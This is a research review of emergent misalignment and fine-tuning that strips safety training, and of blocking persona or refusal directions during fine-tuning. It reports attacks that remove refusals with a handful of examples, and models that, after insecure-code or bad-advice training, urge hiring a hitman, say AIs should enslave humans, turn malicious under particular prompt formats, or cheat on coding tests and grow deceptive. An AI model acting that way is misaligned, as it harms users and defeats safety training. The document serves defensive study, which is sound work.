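# Removing or holding persona and refusal directions during fine-tuning: what it shows about emergent misalignment and the loss of safety training

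## Two ways fine-tuning can undo alignment

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to a particular job. The model is normally already aligned, meaning that its developer has trained it to answer helpfully, to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and to behave decently when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Companies such as OpenAI let customers upload examples and get back a fine-tuned model, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights (its learned numerical parameters) are public.

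Harmful fine-tuning trains a model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which makes it stop refusing. This report calls this safety removal. Narrow fine-tuning trains a model on one kind of bad output, such as code with security holes, and can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Researchers have found single directions inside these models that track whether the model is about to refuse, and others that track whether it is answering as a malicious character. A developer could remove such a direction during fine-tuning, or hold it fixed, and see whether the damage still happens. The result would be some evidence about where in a model its values are held.

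### Safety removal

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They took 10 harmful instructions with harmful answers from an existing Anthropic dataset and used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on them for five passes, for less than $0.20. Then they gave the model 330 other harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after training on 10 examples, which took five weight updates, and to 80.3% after training on 50.

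The training data did not have to be harmful. Ten non-toxic examples that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" raised its harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. One pass over Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, raised it from 5.5% to 31.8%, a smaller increase that a customer could cause by accident. Qi and colleagues concluded that current safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model".

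Both of those models have long been superseded, but the problem remains. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reviews later attacks and describes the same pattern in proprietary models and under cheaper training methods, where models stop refusing within the first few training steps but keep their general ability. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) treats fine-tuning as a threat to safety even when the customer's data contain nothing harmful. Filtering the data is therefore not enough, so the defence in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) hardens the model before any customer's data arrive.

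### The insecure-code experiment

Emergent misalignment became a research subject in February 2025 with a preprint that Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) later extended in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each, a user asks for help with some code, and the answer contains only code with a security vulnerability, without any comment or warning. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks.

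Surprisingly, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to questions about other things. The main test was eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world and what a user who has had enough of her husband should do. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers recommended hiring a hitman, and others said AIs should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers had selected these questions, so the 20% figure can be used to compare models but does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

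One control model was fine-tuned on secure code written for the same requests, and it stayed aligned. Another, the educational control, was fine-tuned on the same insecure code as the misaligned model, but the user in its training examples asked for vulnerable code and gave a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. It showed no comparable misalignment either, so the code itself cannot be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the misalignment depends on the intent the training examples imply, since giving a novice dangerous code without warning is malicious in a way that giving it to a teacher who asked for it is not.

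The third control, a case of safety removal, was a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It complied, but it did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code model did become broadly misaligned, but it "mostly refuses harmful requests", as Evans (2025) said in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the work.

The educational framing prevents most of the misalignment, but in at least one model it hides some of it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. The rate rose to 7.1% when they added wording that resembled the training prompts, with a mention of class materials and legitimate purposes. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the added wording. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

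Training data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in GPT-4o by fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects did not produce it. Their bad-advice datasets caused more misalignment than insecure code, which is one reason many later experiments use bad medical advice instead.

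### How an answer counts as misaligned

Most of this work uses the same scoring method. A second language model, the judge, reads each question and answer and scores the answer from 0 to 100, separately for alignment with human values and for coherence. Answers that score below 50 on coherence are discarded, and the rest count as misaligned if they score below 30 on alignment. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* gives the judge prompts and cut-offs.

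The coherence floor matters a good deal in experiments that tamper with a model's internals. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) added a misalignment-inducing vector to an unmodified model at increasing strengths. Misalignment rose with the vector's strength until the model began to produce broken text. The share of answers that were both coherent and misaligned then fell, which looks like recovery, but most of the answers that were still coherent were misaligned. Models fine-tuned in the ordinary way stayed fully coherent, so the floor did not affect their results. A lower misalignment rate after an intervention is therefore little evidence of better alignment until one knows how the intervention affected coherence.

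Low misalignment scores are also hard to interpret. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, describes models fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic preferences and, separately, on scatological ones. Neither dataset had malicious content, yet 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) met the usual criterion for misalignment in one case, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) in the other. Some published rates for smaller models fine-tuned on insecure code are no higher. A rate of 5% is therefore weak evidence that a model has taken on a malicious character.

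A model that gives no misaligned answers to the standard questions may still give them under other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Under a system prompt that asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the figure was 25.0%. Researchers should test any method meant to prevent emergent misalignment on questions of that kind as well as the standard eight.

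Research groups also measure misalignment differently. Wang and colleagues asked their models 44 questions and graded the answers by a stricter rubric, which counts an answer as misaligned only if it shows malicious intent or promotes something illegal or unethical. Their percentages are therefore not directly comparable with those of Betley's group.

### Directions, latents and two kinds of training

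A language model of the usual design, a transformer, processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step from layer $l$ to the next as

$$\tilde{x}^{(l)} = x^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x^{(l)}), \qquad x^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}^{(l)}),$$

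where Attn, the attention part of the layer, brings in information from earlier tokens and MLP, a small network, works on each token separately. Nothing overwrites the vector wholesale, so whatever one layer adds remains available to later layers unless something cancels it.

A direction is a vector $\hat{r}$ of length one in this space. The coordinate of an activation $x$ along it is the number $\hat{r}^{\top}x$. Many researchers believe that models represent concepts roughly this way, with a coordinate that rises when the concept is relevant. The coordinate along a refusal direction rises when the model is about to refuse, and the coordinate along a persona direction rises when the model answers as a misaligned character.

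One source of candidate directions is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, called a latent, has its own direction. The autoencoder that Wang and colleagues built for GPT-4o had about 2.1 million latents.

Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes them and trains a pair of small matrices beside each chosen weight matrix $W$, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. The product $BA$ has low rank, so it can change the layer's output along only a few dimensions. Either method can cause both kinds of damage. Qi's group used full fine-tuning in its attack on Llama, and others have since removed refusals with LoRA. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), insecure-code training reduced alignment in two GPT models with full fine-tuning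 and in two of Alibaba's Qwen models with rank-32 LoRA. Still, a method that blocks one direction might not work equally well against an update limited to 32 dimensions and one without that limit.

### The puzzle, and three accounts

The two effects are hard to fit into one picture of what alignment training does. If ten examples and five weight updates can remove a model's refusals, safety training looks like a thin layer over a model that could produce the harmful text all along. The insecure-code result suggests a more general change. None of the 6,000 coding tasks concerns marriage or world government, yet training on them changes the model's answers on both subjects, as if it had changed the character the model plays.

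The broad change seems to need more data. *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, The Decoder's news report on the original study, notes that models trained on only 500 unique examples showed little misalignment. This result is only loosely comparable with Qi's ten examples, because the models and measures differ.

Evans offers a rough explanation of why the change is so broad. An aligned assistant would rarely write such code and a malicious one often would, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. Malice confined to coding would fit the data, but the data contain no examples of good behaviour elsewhere to keep it there, so it spreads.

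Even a change with broad effects can be easy to make and reverse if it only strengthens something the model already had. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a plain-language account of the work by Wang's group, reports that 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring the insecure-code model back to 0% misalignment. The work of Dubiński's group suggests that this model should also be tested with coding prompts. The accounts disagree about what fine-tuning strengthens and whether refusals depend on it too.

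One view is that alignment training strengthens a single disposition, which harmful and narrow fine-tuning both weaken. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) states in its subtitle that narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment". In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers trained models from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and found that the better aligned a model was at the start, the more its alignment fell. They interpret this as erosion, although a model that starts out less aligned also has less room to fall. A survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), classifies emergent misalignment under harmful fine-tuning. There is also a hint that the two overlap inside the model, since OpenAI mentions in a footnote that the misaligned-persona latent, in the chat version of GPT-4o, is most active on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to take on an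 abnormal persona.

Under the two-mechanism hypothesis, refusal and the model's general character are separate, and each kind of training data damages a different one. The best behavioural evidence for this is the jailbreak control, because the two fine-tuned models fail in nearly opposite ways. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse. Bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version, which is evidence against the view that emergent misalignment is simply the loss of refusal training. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, however, the version without safety training became more misaligned than the safety-trained one. The difference in behaviour also doesn't prove that there are two mechanisms, since two datasets could affect the same mechanism in different contexts or by different amounts.

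Perhaps neither effect has a compact mechanism, and a model's apparent character is the sum of many partly independent tendencies spread over many directions. Wang and colleagues found ten latents that could each steer GPT-4o towards misalignment, though one had the strongest effect. The models of Dubiński and colleagues, which turn vicious when a prompt has the right format but otherwise behave well, are also a little hard to explain with a single direction that controls behaviour in general.

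If emergent misalignment and the loss of safety training share a mechanism, blocking a single direction during fine-tuning should protect against both. If they have separate mechanisms, it should protect against only one. If the model's values are spread widely enough that fine-tuning can still change them through other directions, it should protect against neither for long.

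## How a direction is removed or held fixed during training, and what each result would mean

Researchers can block a direction during fine-tuning in several ways. Some methods change the activations passed to later layers, some change what the model can learn, and some do both. Two groups could therefore block the same direction, train on the same data and still get opposite results.

Each training step has a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass, the model processes some training examples, and a loss function measures how far its predictions are from the answers in the data. The backward pass computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a small change in each activation and weight. An algorithm called the optimiser then moves the weights slightly against the gradient to lower the loss. Anything that researchers insert into the residual stream affects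 both passes.

### The operations

All the operations need a direction to start from. For refusal, the usual method compares average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, take it over from Arditi's group. If $\mu$ is the mean activation at the last token of the harmful requests and $\nu$ the mean for the harmless ones, the direction at that layer is

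$$\hat r = \frac{\mu-\nu}{\lVert \mu-\nu\rVert}.$$

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, get a persona direction from the same kind of subtraction, using misaligned and aligned answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, an unmodified model processes the same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after one describing a cautious speaker. The differences between the two runs give up to four directions per layer.

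Projection sets the coordinate along $\hat r$ to zero and leaves everything at right angles to it alone:

$$h' = h - \hat r(\hat r^{\top}h).$$

Projecting out $\hat r$ also removes the gradient's component along $\hat r$ in the backward pass. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the projected activation $h'$, earlier layers receive $g-\hat r(\hat r^{\top}g)$. To project out several directions at once, researchers replace $\hat r\hat r^{\top}$ with $QQ^{\top}$, where the columns of $Q$ are an orthonormal basis for those directions.

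Clamping removes the coordinate in the same way and then puts a chosen value $c$ in its place:

$$h' = h - \hat r(\hat r^{\top}h) + c\,\hat r.$$

The activation's component along the direction can be held at a constant or at the value the original model had at the same token. The second option requires running a frozen copy of the original model alongside the one being trained. Steering is simpler because it only adds a multiple of the direction to the activation: $h' = h + a\,\hat r$.

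A penalty leaves the activations as they are and adds a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(\hat r^{\top}h - c)^2.$$

Du and colleagues softly clamp the refusal coordinate by penalising the absolute difference between it and its value before fine-tuning. They sum this penalty over all layers and all tokens of the training answer, and weight it by $\alpha$. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) freeze the model and train small modules that edit its activations from $h$ to $\tilde h$. Their penalty is $\lVert P(\tilde h-h)\rVert^2$, where $P$ projects onto a subspace of several refusal directions, so it discourages only the part of an edit that falls inside that subspace.

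The penalty in *BLOCK-EM* (2026) applies to the latents of a sparse autoencoder and works in one direction only:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{block}}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_{t,k}-z^{\text{base}}_{t,k}\big)^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z^{\text{base}}_{t,k}-z_{t,k}\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $T$ is the set of tokens the model is learning to produce, $z_{t,k}$ is the activation of latent $k$ at token $t$, and $z^{\text{base}}_{t,k}$ is that activation in the original model. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The penalty therefore applies to a latent in $K^+$, the group linked to misalignment, only when it rises above its original value, and to a latent in $K^-$ only when it falls below, so movement away from misalignment is not penalized.

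Finally, researchers can leave the activations alone and filter the weight updates. For a weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, the filtered gradient is

$$\nabla W \leftarrow (I-\hat r\hat r^{\top})\nabla W,$$

which stops the optimiser from changing what $W$ itself writes along $\hat r$.

### A worked example

In a two-dimensional residual stream with $\hat r=(1,0)$ and $h=(3,4)$, the coordinate of $h$ along $\hat r$ is 3. We assume the gradient from later layers is always $(2,1)$, so that the operations are easy to compare. In a real model, this gradient would depend on what the later layers received.

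| Operation | Later layers receive | Gradient passed back |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | (2, 1) |
| Projection | (0, 4) | (0, 1) |
| Clamping to 1 | (1, 4) | (0, 1) |
| Steering by −2 | (1, 4) | (2, 1) |
| Penalty towards 1, with λ = 0.5 | (3, 4) | (4, 1) |
| Weight-gradient projection | (3, 4) | (2, 1), but this layer's own weights get only (0, 1) |

Projection sets the first number to zero whatever it was before. Changing the original number can't affect the loss, so its gradient is zero. The same is true of clamping, which sets the first number to 1.

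Steering by −2 gives later layers the same $(1,4)$ as clamping does, but the steered coordinate is the original minus 2, so it changes whenever the original does. The full gradient therefore passes back through the steering step, and the optimiser can still change the activation along $\hat r$.

Over many training steps, the optimiser can compensate for steering and defeat its purpose. Suppose the training data are easiest to fit when later layers receive a coordinate of 3. Under steering by −2, the optimiser can produce that value by raising the underlying coordinate to 5. When the researchers stop steering, later layers receive 5, which is higher than if the researchers had never steered. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that this kind of compensation explains why steering away from the persona direction made one of their models more misaligned.

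The penalty adds $2\times0.5\times(3-1)=2$ to the first component of the gradient, which pulls the coordinate towards the target $c=1$. If the training data pull it upwards with a steady slope $s$, the coordinate settles at $c+s/(2\lambda)$, so a larger $\lambda$ brings it closer to the target but never all the way. In this simple setting, an absolute-value penalty like Du's would hold the coordinate exactly at the target, but only while the penalty's weight was greater than the pull from the data.

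Asif and Amiri also measure how much ordinary fine-tuning interferes with refusal. They divide the length of the part of an update that lies inside the refusal subspace by the length of the whole update. For an update along $(2,1)$, this ratio is $2/\sqrt5$, or about 0.89, which would count as heavy interference.

Weight-gradient projection is the weakest of these constraints. Later layers can still use the coordinate along $\hat r$, and earlier layers can change that coordinate by changing the input to $W$, even if $W$ itself doesn't change along $\hat r$. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, filtering the weight gradient left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the filter, while projecting the same subspace out of the activations eliminated it. The two experiments trained different sets of weight matrices, so each result is comparable only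 with its own control. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to assume that if one operation fails, the other will too.

The table describes only the layer where researchers intervene. If they project out $\hat r$ at one layer, the next layer can write along it again. The projection in that study applied to three of the model's 48 layers, so the direction was still available in the others.

### Why researchers switch the intervention off before testing

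The test is meant to show what the weights learned while the direction was blocked. Leaving the intervention on during the test would mix in its immediate effect on the model's answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, projecting the persona subspace out of an already misaligned model as it generated answers removed 36% of the misalignment. A test with the projection still on could therefore show an improvement even if blocking the subspace during training had prevented none of the damage.

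Projecting out the refusal direction would cause the opposite error. A model without that direction complies with harmful requests whether or not fine-tuning has damaged its refusals, so every model would look unsafe.

Drake and Eberstadt and the persona-subspace study both removed their projections before generating test answers, partly for a practical reason. A customer who downloads the fine-tuned weights will probably run them in the ordinary way, so a defence that needs a permanent change to the forward pass would not be in place.

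Switching the intervention off puts the model in a state that did not occur in training. Later layers that learned to work with a coordinate of zero along the direction now receive whatever value the earlier layers write there. This can expose compensation the model learned under steering, or bring back a behaviour that projection had only suppressed.

### Blocking means something different for each direction

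The arguments in this part are deductions from the operations, not experimental findings.

If a malicious persona would help a model predict insecure code, narrow fine-tuning would normally strengthen that persona. Removing the persona direction during training fixes the activations' component along it at zero, so the optimiser cannot reduce the loss by increasing that component and has to fit the code in some other way. However, zero may not be the normal value for an aligned model. If the normal value is negative, setting it to zero moves the model slightly towards misalignment, and holding it at its original value would be a cleaner test.

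Removing the refusal direction during harmful fine-tuning has almost the opposite effect. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test for a refusal direction partly by checking that the model answers harmful requests when they project the direction out. Such a model gives roughly the answers that the harmful dataset would teach before any training, so the loss starts lower and changing refusal would reduce it less. The model's refusals might then survive the training and return when the researchers switch the projection off. In that case the intervention would have protected refusal by supplying the trained behaviour in advance. Adding the persona direction during narrow fine-tuning relies on the same idea.

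Projection would also protect the weights that use the refusal coordinate. Suppose a later layer computes a refusal score $w^{\top}h'$. The gradient for $w$ is proportional to $h'$. Projection makes $h'$ equal to $(0,4)$, so the first entry of $w$, which sets how strongly the layer responds to $\hat r$, gets no gradient. Clamping to 1 makes $h'$ equal to $(1,4)$, so that entry can change. The protection would be partial in a real model, because layers also rescale their inputs and a LoRA update can alter the response to $\hat r$ as a side effect of learning something else.

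The effect of projecting out a direction during training depends on the training data. Xie's group, for example, trains on refusals rather than compliant answers while projecting out the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. This keeps the model from relying on its usual route to refusal and is meant to make it build others. The method is a defence against jailbreak prompts, and its designers put fine-tuning attacks outside its scope.

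Clamping the refusal coordinate at its original value makes the training data harder to fit. On a harmful request the original coordinate is high, and the clamp keeps it high while training pushes the model to comply. The optimiser can't lower the coordinate, but it can change how later layers respond to it. With $h'=(3,4)$ and $w=(1,0)$, the refusal score is 3. Changing $w$ to $(0,0)$ reduces the score to 0, and changing it to $(1,-1)$ reduces it to −1. The model could therefore stop refusing while its refusal coordinate stayed fixed, so a failed clamp would not prove that the direction had nothing to do with refusal.

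### What each account predicts

The predictions are clearest if researchers project out the persona direction and clamp the refusal coordinate at its original value. The table shows whether the damage is prevented in each combination, where the damage is emergent misalignment for narrow data and safety removal for harmful data. It lists the three accounts from the previous section first, then four asymmetric possibilities.

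| If this is true | Persona removed, narrow data | Persona removed, harmful data | Refusal clamped, narrow data | Refusal clamped, harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of damage weaken one disposition | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Character and refusal are separate mechanisms | Prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Prevented |
| Values are spread over many directions | Not for long | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not for long |
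| Harmful training removes refusals by changing character | Prevented | Prevented | Not prevented | Prevented |
| Narrow training changes character by weakening refusal | Prevented | Not prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Only character has a compact mechanism | Prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not for long |
| Only refusal has a compact mechanism | Not for long | Not prevented | Not prevented | Prevented |

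These predictions assume that the block works and that training doesn't get around it in later layers, an assumption that is least safe in the last column. If researchers removed the refusal direction instead of clamping it, a "prevented" result in that column would be easier to get and would be weaker evidence of where refusal is stored.

Researchers can't decide between the accounts by testing one direction on one kind of data. For instance, if removing the persona direction prevents emergent misalignment, that result fits five of the seven rows. To distinguish a shared mechanism from separate ones, researchers need the tests in the two middle columns, where they block one direction and train on the data associated with the other.

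It already seems unlikely that narrow training causes broad misalignment by weakening refusal. The insecure-code model mostly kept refusing, and a version of GPT-4o that was never trained to refuse still became misaligned.

Drake and Eberstadt give some geometric evidence against explaining emergent misalignment as a single general loss of alignment. They took the difference between the instruction-tuned model and its base model as an alignment axis, and measured how far fine-tuning moved the activations along it. Training on insecure code and on secure code moved the instruction-tuned model back towards its base by about the same amount, with cosines between −0.75 and −0.80, under both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Only LoRA training on insecure code moved the model towards the persona direction, and only that training made it broadly misaligned. The alignment axis and the persona direction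 were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of magnitude 0.04 to 0.06.

This is good evidence that movement back towards the base model doesn't cause emergent misalignment by itself. It is weaker evidence about refusal, because the alignment axis includes everything that instruction tuning changed. Directions at right angles also don't necessarily work through separate mechanisms. Asif and Amiri point out that earlier work on refusal found such directions still affected one another when researchers intervened on them.

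A null result in the middle columns may also mean that the intervention had little to change. Requests for ordinary code rarely provoke refusals, so the refusal coordinate is probably already low, and clamping it changes almost nothing. The null result would still be consistent with the separate-mechanisms account, but it would be stronger evidence if the same clamp had worked on harmful data.

### False readings and the checks that exclude them

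If blocking a direction appears to prevent both emergent misalignment and the loss of refusal, the two may share a mechanism, or the block may have impaired training. A model that learns nothing from insecure code or harmful examples won't become misaligned or stop refusing because of them.

The usual first check is to remove a random subspace of the same size. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removing the four-dimensional persona subspace reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random four-dimensional subspace left it at 27.5%. So the projection procedure itself didn't cause the drop. But four random dimensions out of 5,120 contain on average less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length, far less than the persona subspace contained, so the random projection removed almost nothing that the model was using. A better control would be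 a subspace with an unrelated meaning that the model uses just as heavily, which the study did not test. The study also used only one random subspace, in three training runs.

Researchers should also check that the model learned the narrow task, which it apparently did not in the same study. Before the intervention, 90.2% of the fine-tuned model's answers that counted gave the reckless financial advice its narrow data had taught it, and with the persona subspace removed, none did. The projection may have stopped the advice from generalising, or stopped the model from acting as a reckless adviser at all.

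This is hard to resolve because the study used the same alignment score for narrow and broad behaviour, with different cut-offs. Anything that raised alignment everywhere would therefore make the narrow behaviour disappear from the results. A narrow task with its own measure is better. With insecure code, for example, a judge can look for vulnerabilities without considering whether the model seems malicious.

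In harmful fine-tuning, compliance with harmful requests is both what the data teach and the damage a defence should prevent, so researchers can't require a successful defence to let the model learn it. They can instead mix in a harmless task and check whether the model learned that. Du and colleagues trained on reasoning and general dialogue, and found that weights of 1 or 2 on their penalty preserved more safety but reduced the improvement on the task, while weights of 0.1 or 0.2 typically did not reduce it. When researchers are testing whether harmful training also causes broad misalignment, they can treat compliance as the narrow task, and should confirm that the model learned it before they interpret a low misalignment rate.

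When a block prevents neither kind of damage, the researchers may have chosen a bad direction. They can test the direction on a finished model, without further training. Xie and colleagues require that adding a refusal direction make the model refuse even harmless requests, and that projecting it out make the model answer harmful ones. A persona direction passes the equivalent test if adding it to an aligned model causes misalignment and projecting it out of a misaligned model reduces misalignment. The model the direction comes from also matters. When Drake and Eberstadt took a persona direction from a model trained on code and projected it out of one trained on bad medical advice, misalignment did not fall, but projecting out the medical model's own direction roughly halved it.

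A direction can pass these tests at the start and go out of date during training. Du's group recalculated the refusal direction as fine-tuning went on and found that it turned away from the original, most sharply in the first pass through the data. Asif and Amiri measure the same kind of drift for a subspace as

$$1-\frac1k\lVert B_0^{\top}B_t\rVert_*,$$

where the $k$ columns of $B_0$ and $B_t$ span the refusal subspaces before and during training, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. For a single direction this is one minus the absolute cosine of the angle between the old direction and the new one. Updating the direction during training sounds like the obvious remedy, but Xie's group tried it, found the results unstable and went back to a direction calculated in advance.

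The other explanation for a double failure is rerouting, in which the direction was right but training produced the same behaviour another way. This happened with the latent penalty in *BLOCK-EM*, where misalignment returned with longer training. With rerouting, the direction works at inference and the block delays the damage, but the damage comes back even though the blocked coordinate stays at the value the researchers set. A bad direction should fail from the start. Researchers can tell the two apart only if they test at several points during training and continue well past the point where an unprotected model shows the damage.

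## Persona and refusal directions in models already trained

In trained models, researchers have found some directions that control misalignment and others that control refusal. They disagree about how much of either behaviour a single direction explains.

### The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues found their persona direction by comparing GPT-4o with fine-tuned copies of itself. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of the base model, which is GPT-4o before any chat training. They expected pre-training to have formed the concepts that matter for generalisation already. Then they ran the chat model and its misaligned copies on their evaluation questions and calculated, for each latent $k$,

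$$\Delta_k=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\big(z^{\text{tuned}}_{t,k}-z^{\text{orig}}_{t,k}\big),$$

where $z_{t,k}$ is the latent's activation at token $t$, and $T$ contains all the tokens outside the system message. A large $\Delta_k$ means that fine-tuning made the latent more active. They averaged this change over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and kept the 1,000 latents that had risen most.

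A rise in activation is only correlated with misalignment, so they next steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents. For the 40 that produced the most misalignment, they raised the steering strength as far as they could without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. This left the ten latents mentioned earlier. Subtracting any of them from the misaligned copies reduced misalignment.

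The latent with the strongest effect is called latent #10 because it was tenth in the original ranking. In ordinary web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. When researchers add it, GPT-4o answers like a comically evil character. Wang's group named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm, including one that is most active on long passages of satirical bad advice.

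OpenAI reports that subtracting the toxic persona latent almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. OpenAI also calls this kind of steering a "blunt instrument" because, when it is strong enough to cause misalignment, it sometimes makes answers incoherent or cuts them short.

The latent is a good indicator of emergent misalignment. Its rise distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main set of advice and code models. It also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although misalignment did not appear in the answers until bad examples made up 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data.

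But the latent's activity does not always match the model's behaviour. When Wang's group trained GPT-4o to cheat on coding tests, the latent became more active and the model more deceptive, but the model gave no misaligned answers on the main evaluation. Training on some human-written datasets produced misaligned answers with little activity in the latent. Many of those answers were close to incoherent, and Wang's group thinks they have a different cause.

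The latents also produce different kinds of bad behaviour. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while steering with one of the sarcasm latents caused factual errors. Steering with a single latent never reproduced the mixture of bad behaviours seen in any fine-tuned model. Removing the toxic persona direction during training might therefore prevent some kinds of misalignment but not others.

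### The assistant latent and re-alignment

Narrow fine-tuning also makes some latents less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most. The one that fell furthest, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" latent, is most active on the token marking the start of the assistant's reply. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Other latents in this group could also re-align the models, but all increased incoherence.

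Many of the latents that were best at restoring alignment caused little misalignment when researchers subtracted them from the original GPT-4o. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective, and the misaligned-persona latents as active drivers of misalignment. If an experiment blocks the persona direction during training, the optimiser could still weaken the assistant latent, but that alone should do limited damage if the same asymmetry holds during training.

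Wang's group also tracked the latents while re-aligning the insecure-code model with more fine-tuning. After 35 steps on correct health advice, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. The toxic persona latent fell too, but not to its original level. The model was also more likely to write insecure code than one re-aligned with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the broad misalignment, while secure code reverses more of the original fine-tuning. So a model can pass the standard evaluation while part of the internal change remains.

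### Removing one model's direction from another

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a misalignment direction without using an autoencoder. They took the difference between a misaligned model's average activations over its misaligned answers and over its aligned answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reviews their results. When they removed the direction from layer 24 throughout the model, misalignment fell from 17% to 0.25%. Removing it only at layer 24 reduced misalignment to 4%.

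Soligo's group then removed the same direction from models fine-tuned on other data, which eliminated 90% of the misalignment in one case and 78% in another. The directions they extracted from the different models were also similar, with cosines above 0.8 in all but four layers. This is strong evidence that these models share a direction, but they were all LoRA fine-tunes of one original model, so some of the similarity may come from their common starting point.

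In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the similarity also depends on the format of the training data. They extracted directions from fine-tuned versions of two 32-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and the open model Olmo 3.1. Directions from two datasets were similar when both datasets looked like ordinary conversation, but usually not when one looked like code.

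| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and aesthetic preferences rewritten as code | −0.12 |

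They also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which had given misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced the rate to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%.

The fall to 1.30% is not very impressive because the starting rate is low, and the comparison has no random control. The increase is harder to dismiss, and it agrees with Drake and Eberstadt's finding that a direction from a code-trained model did not help a model trained on medical advice. Anyone who wants to block a persona direction during training should probably extract it from a model trained on similar data, or at least test it on one.

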